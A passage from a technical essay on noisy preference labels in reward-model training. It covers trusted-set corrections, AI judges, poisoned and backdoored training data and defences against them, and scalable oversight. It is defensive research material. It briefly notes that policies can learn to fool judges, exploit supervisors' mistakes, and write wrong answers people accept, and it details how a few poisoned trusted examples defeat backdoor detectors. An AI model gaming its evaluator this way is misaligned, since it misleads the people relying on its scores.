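| IMDB | 1,250 | 36.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| IMDB | 2,500 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 22.3 |
| IMDB | 6,250 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 18.7 |

On SST, 389 trusted labels combined with noisy data and the correction did better than 1,946 trusted labels alone. On IMDB, 2,500 trusted labels with the correction did about as well as 6,250 alone. The noisy data helped in both cases, but the advantage of correction over trusted labels alone shrank as the trusted set grew, from 21 points to 4 on SST.

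With enough trusted labels, learning from them directly can work better than using them only to estimate flip rates. Distillation, an older method, trains a network on the trusted labels and mixes its predictions into the noisy labels. In the weak-classifier experiment on CIFAR-10 with 500 trusted images, distillation had an error of 60.4%, compared with 26.9% for Gold Loss Correction. With 5,000, distillation was slightly better, at 17.8% against 19.2%. On Clothing1M, Hendrycks and colleagues drew trusted sets of various sizes from 50,000 verified images. Gold Loss Correction again had its largest lead with the smallest sets, and accuracy levelled off as the sets grew.

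For reward models, Pan and colleagues varied the size of CleanRM's trusted set from 1% of the training data to its usual 5%. On UltraFeedback, the results stopped improving at about 3%. They describe the dataset as roughly 64,000 prompts with several answers to each, so 3% is about 1,900 labels if they used one answer per prompt and about 7,700 if they used four.

Even the smallest trusted sets worked well. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² stayed above 0.80 at every trusted-set size and every flip rate up to 20%. That dataset has just over 30,000 dialogues, and a fifth of its trusted set is about 300 labels if each dialogue counts once. On UltraFeedback, R² was still above 0.47 with a fifth of the trusted set and a 20% flip rate, close to the 0.483 in the main experiment.

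The effect of noise on the required size is unclear. On UltraFeedback, extra trusted labels helped more at a flip rate of 15% than at 5%, and Pan and colleagues reason that heavier noise requires more verified labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, extra labels helped little at 20%, and they suggest that the noisy data had become the bottleneck. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could account for almost any result. The sweep starts at a fifth of the full set, so it doesn't measure how much the first few hundred trusted labels contribute.

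### Training directly on the trusted labels

All these methods rest on the premise that correcting noisy data beats training on the trusted labels alone. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) dispute this for modern language models. They tested five methods of learning from noisy labels, including Ren and colleagues' reweighting rule and COSINE, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. They used eight English text datasets, with tasks such as identifying a news article's topic or finding names in a sentence. Simple rules, such as keyword matches, had produced the noisy labels.

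Several of these methods relied on clean validation sets, often with thousands of examples, to choose settings and decide when to stop, even though they seem to need no trusted labels for training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the clean validation labels with noisy ones, the trained models were barely more accurate than the rules that had produced the labels, and no better than models with randomly chosen settings. About 30 clean examples per class restored most of the benefit.

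Those same examples were more useful as training data once there were enough of them. Zhu and colleagues compared COSINE, which used them for validation, with ordinary fine-tuning on the clean examples alone. With fewer than five examples per class, COSINE did better. With ten, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, did better on three of the four text classification datasets. To overtake COSINE at classifying the relation between two terms, fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 examples per class. For finding names, it needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on a harder one with 18 types of name. Even 400 is only 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences that COSINE used.

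Zhu and colleagues did better still by simply training a model on the noisy labels in the ordinary way and then fine-tuning it on the clean ones. With as few as five clean examples per class, this matched or beat most of the elaborate methods, even when those also got a final round of clean fine-tuning. With 50 per class, on six of the eight datasets, the noisy data added less than one point to fine-tuning on clean examples alone.

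This contradicts the film-review results above, and pretraining is the likely reason. Both teams used IMDB. Hendrycks and colleagues' network learned the meaning of words from scratch and still had an error of 37% after 1,250 trusted reviews. Zhu and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on billions of words, and 20 clean reviews were enough to overtake COSINE. They also tried versions with much less pretraining, and one pretrained on only a million words fitted the noisy labels sooner than the right ones and struggled to become more accurate than the noisy labels.

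The choice of clean examples also mattered. Fine-tuning worked best when about half of the clean labels contradicted the noisy ones, and accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% agreed. A clean label that confirms the noisy one can reinforce bias the model has already learned. A random audit is the best sample for measuring errors, but it is a poor one for fine-tuning when the flip rate is 20%, because 80% of its clean labels agree with the noisy ones.

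The objection may be weaker for reward models. RoBERTa already distinguishes sports news from business news, so a few examples only have to show which label goes with which topic. Twenty comparisons can't teach a model what makes an answer better in medicine, programming and poetry, especially when it has to score answers unlike any in its training data. Keyword rules also make cruder mistakes than annotators or AI judges. But many reward models start from strong language models or earlier reward models, which should reduce the number of labels they need.

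CleanRM's tests don't settle the question because the main comparison lacks both a baseline trained on the trusted labels alone and one trained on the noisy labels and then fine-tuned on the trusted ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend including the second baseline whenever a method uses clean data, even if only for validation, and reporting how many clean examples direct training needs to match the proposed method. Until a test on reward models does both, Zhu and colleagues' results are a good reason to try the simple methods first.

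### AI judges and human labels

Estimating only how good a policy is on average is easier. An AI judge can assess thousands of answers, and people can check a few hundred of them to correct the average without finding out which individual verdicts are wrong.

There are two common ways to correct a judge's acceptance rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the judge's error rates into the formula that CleanRM applies to labels. If a judge rejects 10% of good answers (μ), accepts 30% of bad ones (ν), and accepts 72% overall, then (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70% of the answers are good. Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's, measured on a random sample. If the judge accepts 72% of all answers, and in the sample it accepts 70% while people accept 66%, the corrected figure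 is 72 − 4 = 68%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

The table compares the two methods with averaging the human labels. It assumes that there are 300 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts, that half of the answers are good, and that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

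| Judge's accuracy | Human labels alone | Correction by error rates | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.7 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 5.7 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Correcting for the judge's error rates beats using human labels alone only if the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. Even a judge with 90% accuracy helps only when between 17% and 83% of answers are good, because human labels alone are already precise outside that range. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Users' tastes differ, so even an excellent judge can't predict every vote. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

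Prediction-powered inference does better in the table because it also uses the human labels as direct evidence of how many answers are good, but the labeled answers must be a random sample of those under evaluation. Correction by error rates still works if the calibration set has a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. This method suits a developer who wants to reuse one calibration set for several models, though a policy that learns to fool the judge will change those rates.

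Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain from prediction-powered inference as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = human labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all answers)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With 100 human labels, 2,000 answers and ρ² = 0.4, the result is about 161. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 was worth about 1.5 times the human labels, and 0.6 about 2.3 times. Below 0.2, the gain could be almost nothing. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most a factor of two. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels for each system under comparison, and separate data for tuning the judge's instructions.

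A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one simulation, Arawjo compared two versions of an AI tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, across 60 sessions. The new version was better by 1.5 points out of 25 but wrote shorter text, and the judge favoured longer text. The judge's agreement with people looked excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet its scores showed no difference between the versions. Fifteen human labels per version were enough to correct this, giving an estimated advantage of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

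These savings apply to averages. The 15 labels corrected the comparison between two systems, but they didn't produce a judge that scores individual answers correctly. A policy trained on that judge's scores would still learn to write longer text.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has 100,000 noisy comparisons and enough expert time, about 330 hours, to verify 2,000 of them. A sensible first step is to set aside 600 of the verified comparisons, chosen at random, as a final test set. If a reward model gets 75% of those right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points.

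Another 600 random comparisons can serve as the audit. With these, the developer can estimate a flip rate near 25% to within 3.5 points. Splitting them into two equal groups, for example by whether the longer answer won, gives a separate rate for each group to within 5 points. The sample also has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a corruption that affects 0.5% of labels. If the audit finds very few errors, the developer can stop there and keep the remaining 800 comparisons to check the policy's own answers later.

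If there are many errors, the developer should use the audit results to decide how to choose those 800 labels. If one group has a much higher flip rate, more labels from that group will show whether a separate correction is worthwhile. If no pattern appears, it is better to verify labels that an error detector has flagged or on which two candidate reward models disagree. These will include more of the contradictions that make clean fine-tuning effective, but the developer must leave them out of any estimate of the overall flip rate.

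The developer can then train four reward models: one on the noisy labels, one on the verified labels, one on the noisy labels followed by the verified ones, and one with a correction. About 100 of the audited comparisons, kept out of training, are probably enough to choose settings, and the developer can use the 600 test comparisons to choose between the models. If the corrected model doesn't beat the third, the next budget can go to training labels instead of estimating flip rates.

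## How the trusted set itself can be corrupted

A wrong label in the trusted set does more damage than one in the noisy set, because it affects how a method treats many other labels. In the budget above, 600 audited comparisons represent 100,000, so one mistake in the audit changes the estimated error count by about 167. If the developer splits the audit into forty topics of 15 comparisons, one mistake changes a topic's flip rate by nearly 7 points. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that methods that rely on trusted data are particularly vulnerable to an attacker who compromises it.

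### How trusted labels go wrong

Experts make honest mistakes, and they often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. A label can also become wrong when someone edits the example. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an AI assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, two annotators rechecked 200 pairs, 107 of which the researchers had revised. Both confirmed the original label for all 93 unchanged pairs, but both chose the opposite label for 16 of the revised ones.

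Biased selection of trusted examples can mislead a method even if every label is correct, as Min and colleagues found with a trusted set in which the longer answer was always the preferred one.

A dishonest annotator needs far fewer labels to do harm in the trusted set than in the noisy set. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels, which would be 300 labels in a dataset of 100,000. An attacker who adds false comparisons instead may need a large number of them, according to a proof cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). In a trusted audit of 600 comparisons, an annotator who verifies a tenth of them controls only 60 labels but can move the estimated flip rate by up to 10 percentage points.

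Finally, a trusted set becomes less reliable when a developer uses it both to choose between models and to report how good the chosen one is. Suppose 20 reward models are all right 75% of the time. On 600 test comparisons, the standard deviation of their measured accuracy is about 1.8 points. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average, so the developer will overstate its accuracy by about three points.

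### Independent and shared mistakes

When an expert re-labels a comparison, the audit finds an error only if the trusted label differs from the recorded one. If both are wrong, they agree, and the audit counts the recorded label as correct. With two possible labels,

measured flip rate = r + t − 2b,

where r is the true flip rate, t is the share of trusted labels that are wrong, and b is the share of comparisons in which both labels are wrong. The table uses r = 20% and t = 10%. Its last two columns show the average corrected loss that results, using the earlier formula for wrong estimates.

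| Trusted errors | Both labels wrong | Measured flip rate | Weight on right label | Weight on opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the noisy errors | 2% | 26% | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| Half repeat noisy errors | 5% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| All repeat noisy errors | 10% | 10% | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Independent errors make the estimate too high, so the method overcorrects. Shared errors make it too low, so the method undercorrects and training behaves as if 12.5% of the labels were still wrong. In the middle row, the two effects cancel by coincidence. A larger audit would measure the 26% or the 10% more precisely, but it would not bring either closer to 20%.

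A developer who knows the trusted set's error rate, t = 0.10, can correct for independent errors. If the trusted and noisy labels disagree on 26% of examples, the noisy labels' error rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.20. If the noisy labels share the trusted labels' errors, the two disagree on only 10% of examples. The same calculation then gives (0.10 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the noisy labels contain no errors.

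Shared errors can do more harm when the correction uses separate error rates, because they can then reverse the order of two answers. In the earlier example of length bias, annotators mislabel 5% of the pairs where the longer answer is better (70% of all pairs) and 60% of the rest. Suppose the verifiers also favor long answers and repeat the annotators' mistake in half of all pairs where the shorter answer is better, which makes 15% of the trusted labels wrong. The measured error rates become 4% and 20%, and the corrected preference for the longer answer in those pairs is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.04), or 53%, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. If the same number of trusted errors fell on random pairs, the method would overcorrect, but the shorter answer would stay ahead.

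### Reweighting towards an error

The reweighting rule gives more weight to noisy examples whose gradients agree with the average trusted gradient, so a few trusted errors on one topic can reverse the filter for that topic. Suppose 10 of 500 trusted comparisons concern medicine, and six of those are wrong because the verifiers preferred confident answers to accurate ones. If all ten gradients have the same length and a wrong label reverses the direction, the six wrong labels outweigh the four correct ones. Noisy medical comparisons with the same mistake then get positive weights, and correct ones get zero. If 2% of the 100,000 noisy comparisons are medical, this affects 2,000 comparisons. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because the other topics are unaffected.

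Random errors in the trusted set do less harm than systematic ones because they tend to cancel. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, prove this for Meta-Weight-Net. Their proof requires a symmetric loss on the trusted examples, meaning that the losses for all possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the model predicts. Labels replaced at random then contribute, on average, only a constant to the loss. A constant has no gradient, so the trusted gradient becomes shorter but keeps its average direction. The proof does not cover errors that always mislabel one class as another.

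Ghosh and Lan tested this by corrupting 1,000 trusted images in the same way as the rest. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Data and noise | No correction | Clean trusted set | Corrupted trusted set, ordinary loss | Corrupted trusted set, symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
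| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.8 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.0 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

With the symmetric loss, the corrupted trusted set worked about as well as a clean one, even with flip noise. But accuracy is a poor measure of whether the filter worked. On CIFAR-10 with 20% flip noise, using the corrupted set with the ordinary loss tended to give wrong labels higher weights than correct ones (an AUC of 0.25, against 0.95 with a clean set). The network still reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 90.3% with the clean set. Much of the gain in this test must have come from something other than the filter, as it did with the random weights that Ren and colleagues tried.

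### Experiments with contaminated trusted sets

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (*META-SIFT*, 2022) contaminated the trusted sets of five methods. They tested one, Meta-Weight-Net, on randomly flipped labels. The other four deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a trained model give an output the attacker chose. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding manipulated ("poisoned") examples to the training data.

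| Method and measure | Bad examples in trusted set | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Without the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Weight-Net, accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Frequency detector, poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% (guessing) |
| MNTD, AUC for spotting poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
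| I-BAU, attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |

Zeng and colleagues found that Meta-Weight-Net kept more than half of its gain when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. The drop was larger than the 1.6 points Ghosh and Lan measured on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, probably because Zeng and colleagues used only ten trusted images per class, so random errors were less likely to cancel out.

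The frequency detector failed after a single poisoned image entered its trusted set, probably because such a detector learns what normal data look like from the trusted images, so a poisoned image among them makes the attack look normal. Other detectors are less fragile. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the AUC of one detector fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of its trusted images contained the same attack as the test data. When 1% contained a different attack, the AUC did not change. As in the flip-rate arithmetic, the harmful errors are those that match the errors the method is meant to detect.

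### What human inspectors miss

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could keep poisoned images out. They built 16 datasets of 1,000 images, poisoned 10% of each dataset with a different attack, and recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector checked one dataset, deciding whether each image was clean and matched its label.

The inspectors caught 91.7% of images with flipped labels and about 89% of those in which the attacker had changed both the image and the label. They missed more than 86% of the images that the attacker had altered but left correctly labeled, which is hardly better than guessing. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

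In a dataset of 1,000 images with 100 flipped labels, about 8 wrong images and 818 correct ones would pass inspection, lowering the error rate from 10% to about 1%. That rate is low enough for estimating a flip rate, but one poisoned image in 100 was enough to disable the frequency detector. For altered images with correct labels, inspection lowers the error rate only to about 9.5%.

These results come from one collection of small photographs, in which a wrong label is usually obvious. Judging which of two long answers is better is harder, so inspectors would probably catch fewer flipped preferences. Checking only the labels would also miss any comparison that is labeled correctly but contains manipulated text.

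### Evidence from preference data

Pan and colleagues kept CleanRM's trusted set clean in every experiment, so no comparable test exists for it. The closest evidence comes from Jha's study of who supplies the labels. In 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A developer who used the experts to audit the crowd would record that 9.2% as the flip rate, although it doesn't show which group was right.

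Across all 10,461 comparisons, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending only on the rule for turning two conflicting votes into one label. This range is far wider than a 600-comparison audit's margin of error, so auditors need to choose a rule for ties and split votes before anyone sees the results.

An AI judge used to verify the labels may share the labelers' errors. Jha tested three judges, and all agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the experts are right, an audit by one of these judges would miss some of the crowd's mistakes and underestimate the flip rate.

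### Labelling twice

Having two verifiers label each comparison independently is a simple defence against honest mistakes. If each verifier is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of comparisons, and only 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. The developer can also use the agreement rate to estimate t, which is needed to correct the measured flip rate. This method requires twice as many labels, and the developer must decide what to do with the 18% of comparisons on which the verifiers disagree. If the verifiers share all their errors, however, they always agree, and 10% of the labels are still wrong.

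Dropping examples that annotators disagree on makes the trusted set unrepresentative. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output. In MultiPref, only 27.6% of comparisons remain if the two experts must agree with each other and the two crowdworkers must do the same, and Jha notes that these are the easier ones. Noisy labels are usually more accurate on easy comparisons, so an audit using only those comparisons will underestimate the flip rate. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) kept its difficult cases by having three PhD annotators rank research reports separately and then resolve their differences in discussion. The separate rankings show how often the annotators disagreed before they could influence each other.

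### Hidden test questions

Developers mix in questions with known answers to catch careless or dishonest annotators. A person who guesses has about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten two-choice questions right. But an annotator who lies only about one medicine will pass them all unless at least one question covers that medicine.

These test questions also become less effective with reuse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers recognise and flag repeated questions when the pool is small. Workers can also find shortcuts to the right answers. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) invited 26 people with suspicious records to compare the quality of video clips. Fifteen passed the original test questions but failed when the researchers changed the file sizes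 so that file size no longer indicated the right answer.

The shortcut had distorted the results. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters who passed the original questions scored compressed clips −1.9 on average, though the clips should have looked the same as the uncompressed version. Screening with redesigned questions rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the average after screening was −0.1. Naderi and Cutler also included a second hidden set that was not used for screening, and the remaining raters passed it 97.5% of the time.

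Answer length could be a similar shortcut in preference data. If the longer answer wins in most of the test questions, an annotator who always picks the longer answer will often pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) chooses questions on which an existing reward model is confident. This takes little effort but could build that model's biases into the test. A safer set would include questions in which the shorter or less flattering answer is clearly better, and the developer would replace the questions regularly.

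### Automatic sifting and verified errors

When no trusted source exists, a developer can try to extract a clean subset from the noisy data. Ordinary outlier detectors are unreliable for this. In one test, Zeng and colleagues used such a detector to try to select 100 clean images from a class under attack. Every image it chose was poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included about 90 clean ones. Their method, META-SIFT, divides the data so that a model trained on one part performs badly on the other, then selects the examples that most clearly belong to the clean part. The selected subsets were completely clean under a wide range of attacks.

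META-SIFT assumes that bad examples are a minority and differ from the rest, so it doesn't protect against a bias that most annotators share. It is also poor at finding all the bad data. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) discarded the 1,000 images that META-SIFT ranked lowest, which removed at most 21% of the poisoned ones.

SAGE uses examples verified as poisoned as well as clean ones. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, it had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A network trained on other photographs measures how similar each unverified image is to these 22, and similar examples get more weight:

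poison score = weight of the poisoned examples / weight of all verified examples.

SAGE removes an image if its score is at least one half. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, so poisoned examples must have, on average, at least ten times the weight of clean ones before SAGE removes an image.

Against three attacks aimed at a single image, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training data, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. It cut the success rate of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. It found only 126 of 250 poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

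SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when its clean examples included the same number from every class, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were selected at random. For preference data, this supports stratified selection, in which the developer verifies comparisons from every topic and includes both long and short preferred responses. Such a set can still be small. Min and colleagues could detect biased labels with as few as 50 well-chosen comparisons.

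The figure of 22 examples does not include the inspections needed to find the two poisoned ones. If 1% of images are poisoned and inspectors catch about 14% of them, as in Zeng and colleagues' hardest cases, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. Han and colleagues assume that a forensic expert verifies the images. An expert may need to inspect fewer images but spend more time on each.

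Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with poisoned images mislabelled as clean, but its formula suggests some tolerance. If a new poisoned image is equally similar to all the verified poisoned images and the truly clean ones have almost no weight, one mislabelled example gives a score of 2/3, and SAGE still removes the image. With two, the score falls just below one half and the image stays in the training data.

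When an expert audits preference data, the recorded labels they overturn are verified errors. A developer could keep these and search for similar comparisons, but SAGE has been tested only on images. Its similarity measure would also need to reflect why a label is wrong, because two comparisons about the same medicine can have very similar text and opposite errors.

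## When nobody can supply reliable labels

Double labelling, hidden test questions and verified errors all depend on someone who knows the right answers, but for some work nobody does. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a 200-page proof is sound, whether a large program is secure or whether a research plan will pay off. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge.

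Sometimes the right label can be obtained, but it is expensive or slow to get. An expert who needs ten minutes for a comparison may need a month for a long proof, and nobody can verify a sales forecast until the year is over. The methods described so far still apply, with a smaller or later trusted set. They fail when the experts give confident labels that are wrong for the same reasons as everyone else's.

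Suppose 30% of a policy's proofs contain a subtle gap that annotators and experts both miss. Experts will overturn none of these labels, however many proofs they audit, and a reward model that rewards proofs with such gaps will lose no points for this on the final test. RLHF can make the problem worse by teaching a policy to write wrong answers that people accept.

### The factor-of-two limit

When reliable labels are scarce but available, an AI judge does little to reduce the number needed if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. In their set-up, each answer is either good or bad, and the developer wants to estimate what share of the model's answers is good. The developer has a small random sample of true labels and any number of verdicts from the judge. A debiasing method combines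 the two into an estimate that is right on average.

Prediction-powered inference is one such method. If the judge can give unlimited verdicts, the earlier formula implies that each true label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other debiasing method can do better in this set-up. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. The judge can then at most halve the number of true labels a developer needs, for example from 300 to 150.

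The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and an equally fallible judge makes as many of its own. Suppose 90% of the model's answers are good and the judge is wrong about 10% of them. If it wrongly rejects only good answers, it rejects 20% of all answers, half of them by mistake. A rejection is then no better than a coin toss. The judge is even less useful if its errors fall elsewhere:

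| Judge's errors | Agreement with true labels | Worth of 300 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| All are good answers rejected | 90% | 540 |
| Half are good answers rejected, half bad ones accepted | 90% | 374 |
| All are bad answers accepted | 90% | 300 |

In the last row, the judge accepts everything and provides no information, although its agreement rate is still 90%.

An uncorrected judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and grades other models by how often they agree with it. Model A is right on all of those questions and half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. Model B is right on all of them and three quarters of the rest, so its true score is 95%. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it gives a model credit only for wrong answers, so it scores A at 90% and B at 85%. A perfect model would get 80%. When Dorner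 and colleagues used a judge with 79% accuracy to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking changed substantially.

They also measured the possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge express uncertainty as a probability raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two for the strongest models.

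The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. The true labels must also come from a simple random sample, although more elaborate sampling rarely gained much more in the tests. The main theorem covers only unbiased estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. Their method, with separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence, lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best rival method, roughly the gain from 43% more labels.

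Most importantly, the theorem assumes that true labels exist, and doubling their value doesn't help when nobody can supply them. The theorem also applies to evaluation, where the goal is to estimate an average score, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn in training. A model trained on flawed answers can become more accurate than whoever wrote them.

### Training under unreliable supervision

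In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated supervisors who were not good enough at the tasks they supervised. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure the results. In four experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one.

| Task | Supervisor | Trained model | Measure of success |
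|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Correct final answer |
| School mathematics | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Correct final answer |
| Database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Correct result when run |
| Following instructions safely | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o prefers it to a reference answer |

The supervisor was a small model trained on some correct answers. Its answers to new prompts served as unreliable demonstrations. A second version of the same model, trained to choose between two answers, supplied unreliable comparisons.

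The larger models began by imitating the demonstrations. All of them did better than their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. But they also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes and did much worse than the same models trained on correct demonstrations.

Several rounds of preference training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On school mathematics, DPO improved the model when the comparisons were perfect, even though the demonstrations were still flawed. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure with unreliable comparisons to overoptimisation. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, the policy learned to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and when the penalty was strong, the policy stayed too close to a starting model that had already learned wrong answers.

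Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of training the policy on them directly. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat memorised mistakes.
4. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
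5. Replace demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the total per round, starting with those where the supervisor was most confident.

A fresh copy of the original model then learns from the repaired demonstrations. It can differ greatly from the previous version, but it has had no chance to optimise against the supervisor's judgement.

The supervisor only has to be right more often than wrong. Suppose the new answers would correct 15 demonstrations and spoil 15 others. A supervisor who picks the better answer 60% of the time accepts 9 of the corrections and 6 of the spoiled answers, for a net gain of three. At 40%, the supervisor accepts 6 corrections and 9 spoiled answers, so the data get worse. Performance also fell when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without having a supervisor compare the answers.

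Refinement did better than DPO in all four experiments, but the gains were modest. Within each experiment, the results for both methods across all rounds were within about ten percentage points of each other.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people under time pressure. Paid workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, taking one to two minutes each. Others compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds, making 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. One worker explained "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Refinement again improved the model steadily. DPO improved it slowly with a strong penalty, but with a weak one the model improved quickly and then levelled off. The test was slightly unfair to DPO because the team collected comparisons for only one penalty strength and reused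 them for the others.

This is good evidence that unreliable comparisons can be more useful for choosing training examples than for direct optimisation, but weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can judge. The small supervisors had learned from correct answers, which may not exist for such tasks. The human results most resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could usually recognise the better answer even in a hurry. The experiments all used DPO, so a separate reward model might behave differently. If the supervisor mistakes wrong answers for right ones more than half the time, refinement spreads the error, and some source of trusted labels is still necessary.

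### Verifying the easy cases

One possible source of reliable labels is easier work of the same kind. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a developer verifies short proofs and small programs, trains a reward model on the results and hopes that the model will apply the same standard to long proofs and large programs. The labels are all correct, but they do not cover the cases that nobody can judge.

The main objection to relying on easy cases is that they cannot show whether a reward model has learned to reward correct answers or convincing ones. When experts can check a short proof completely, "this proof is sound" and "this proof would convince an expert" give the same label, so a reward model could learn either rule and score 100% on the verified set. The two rules give different labels only on long proofs. A developer can look for this difference by withholding the known answers to some hard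 problems and testing the reward model on them, but problems with known answers may differ from those without.

AI developers already rely on similar transfer, because much of their recent progress comes from training on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on checkable tasks but did less well on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to what a reward model has to do.

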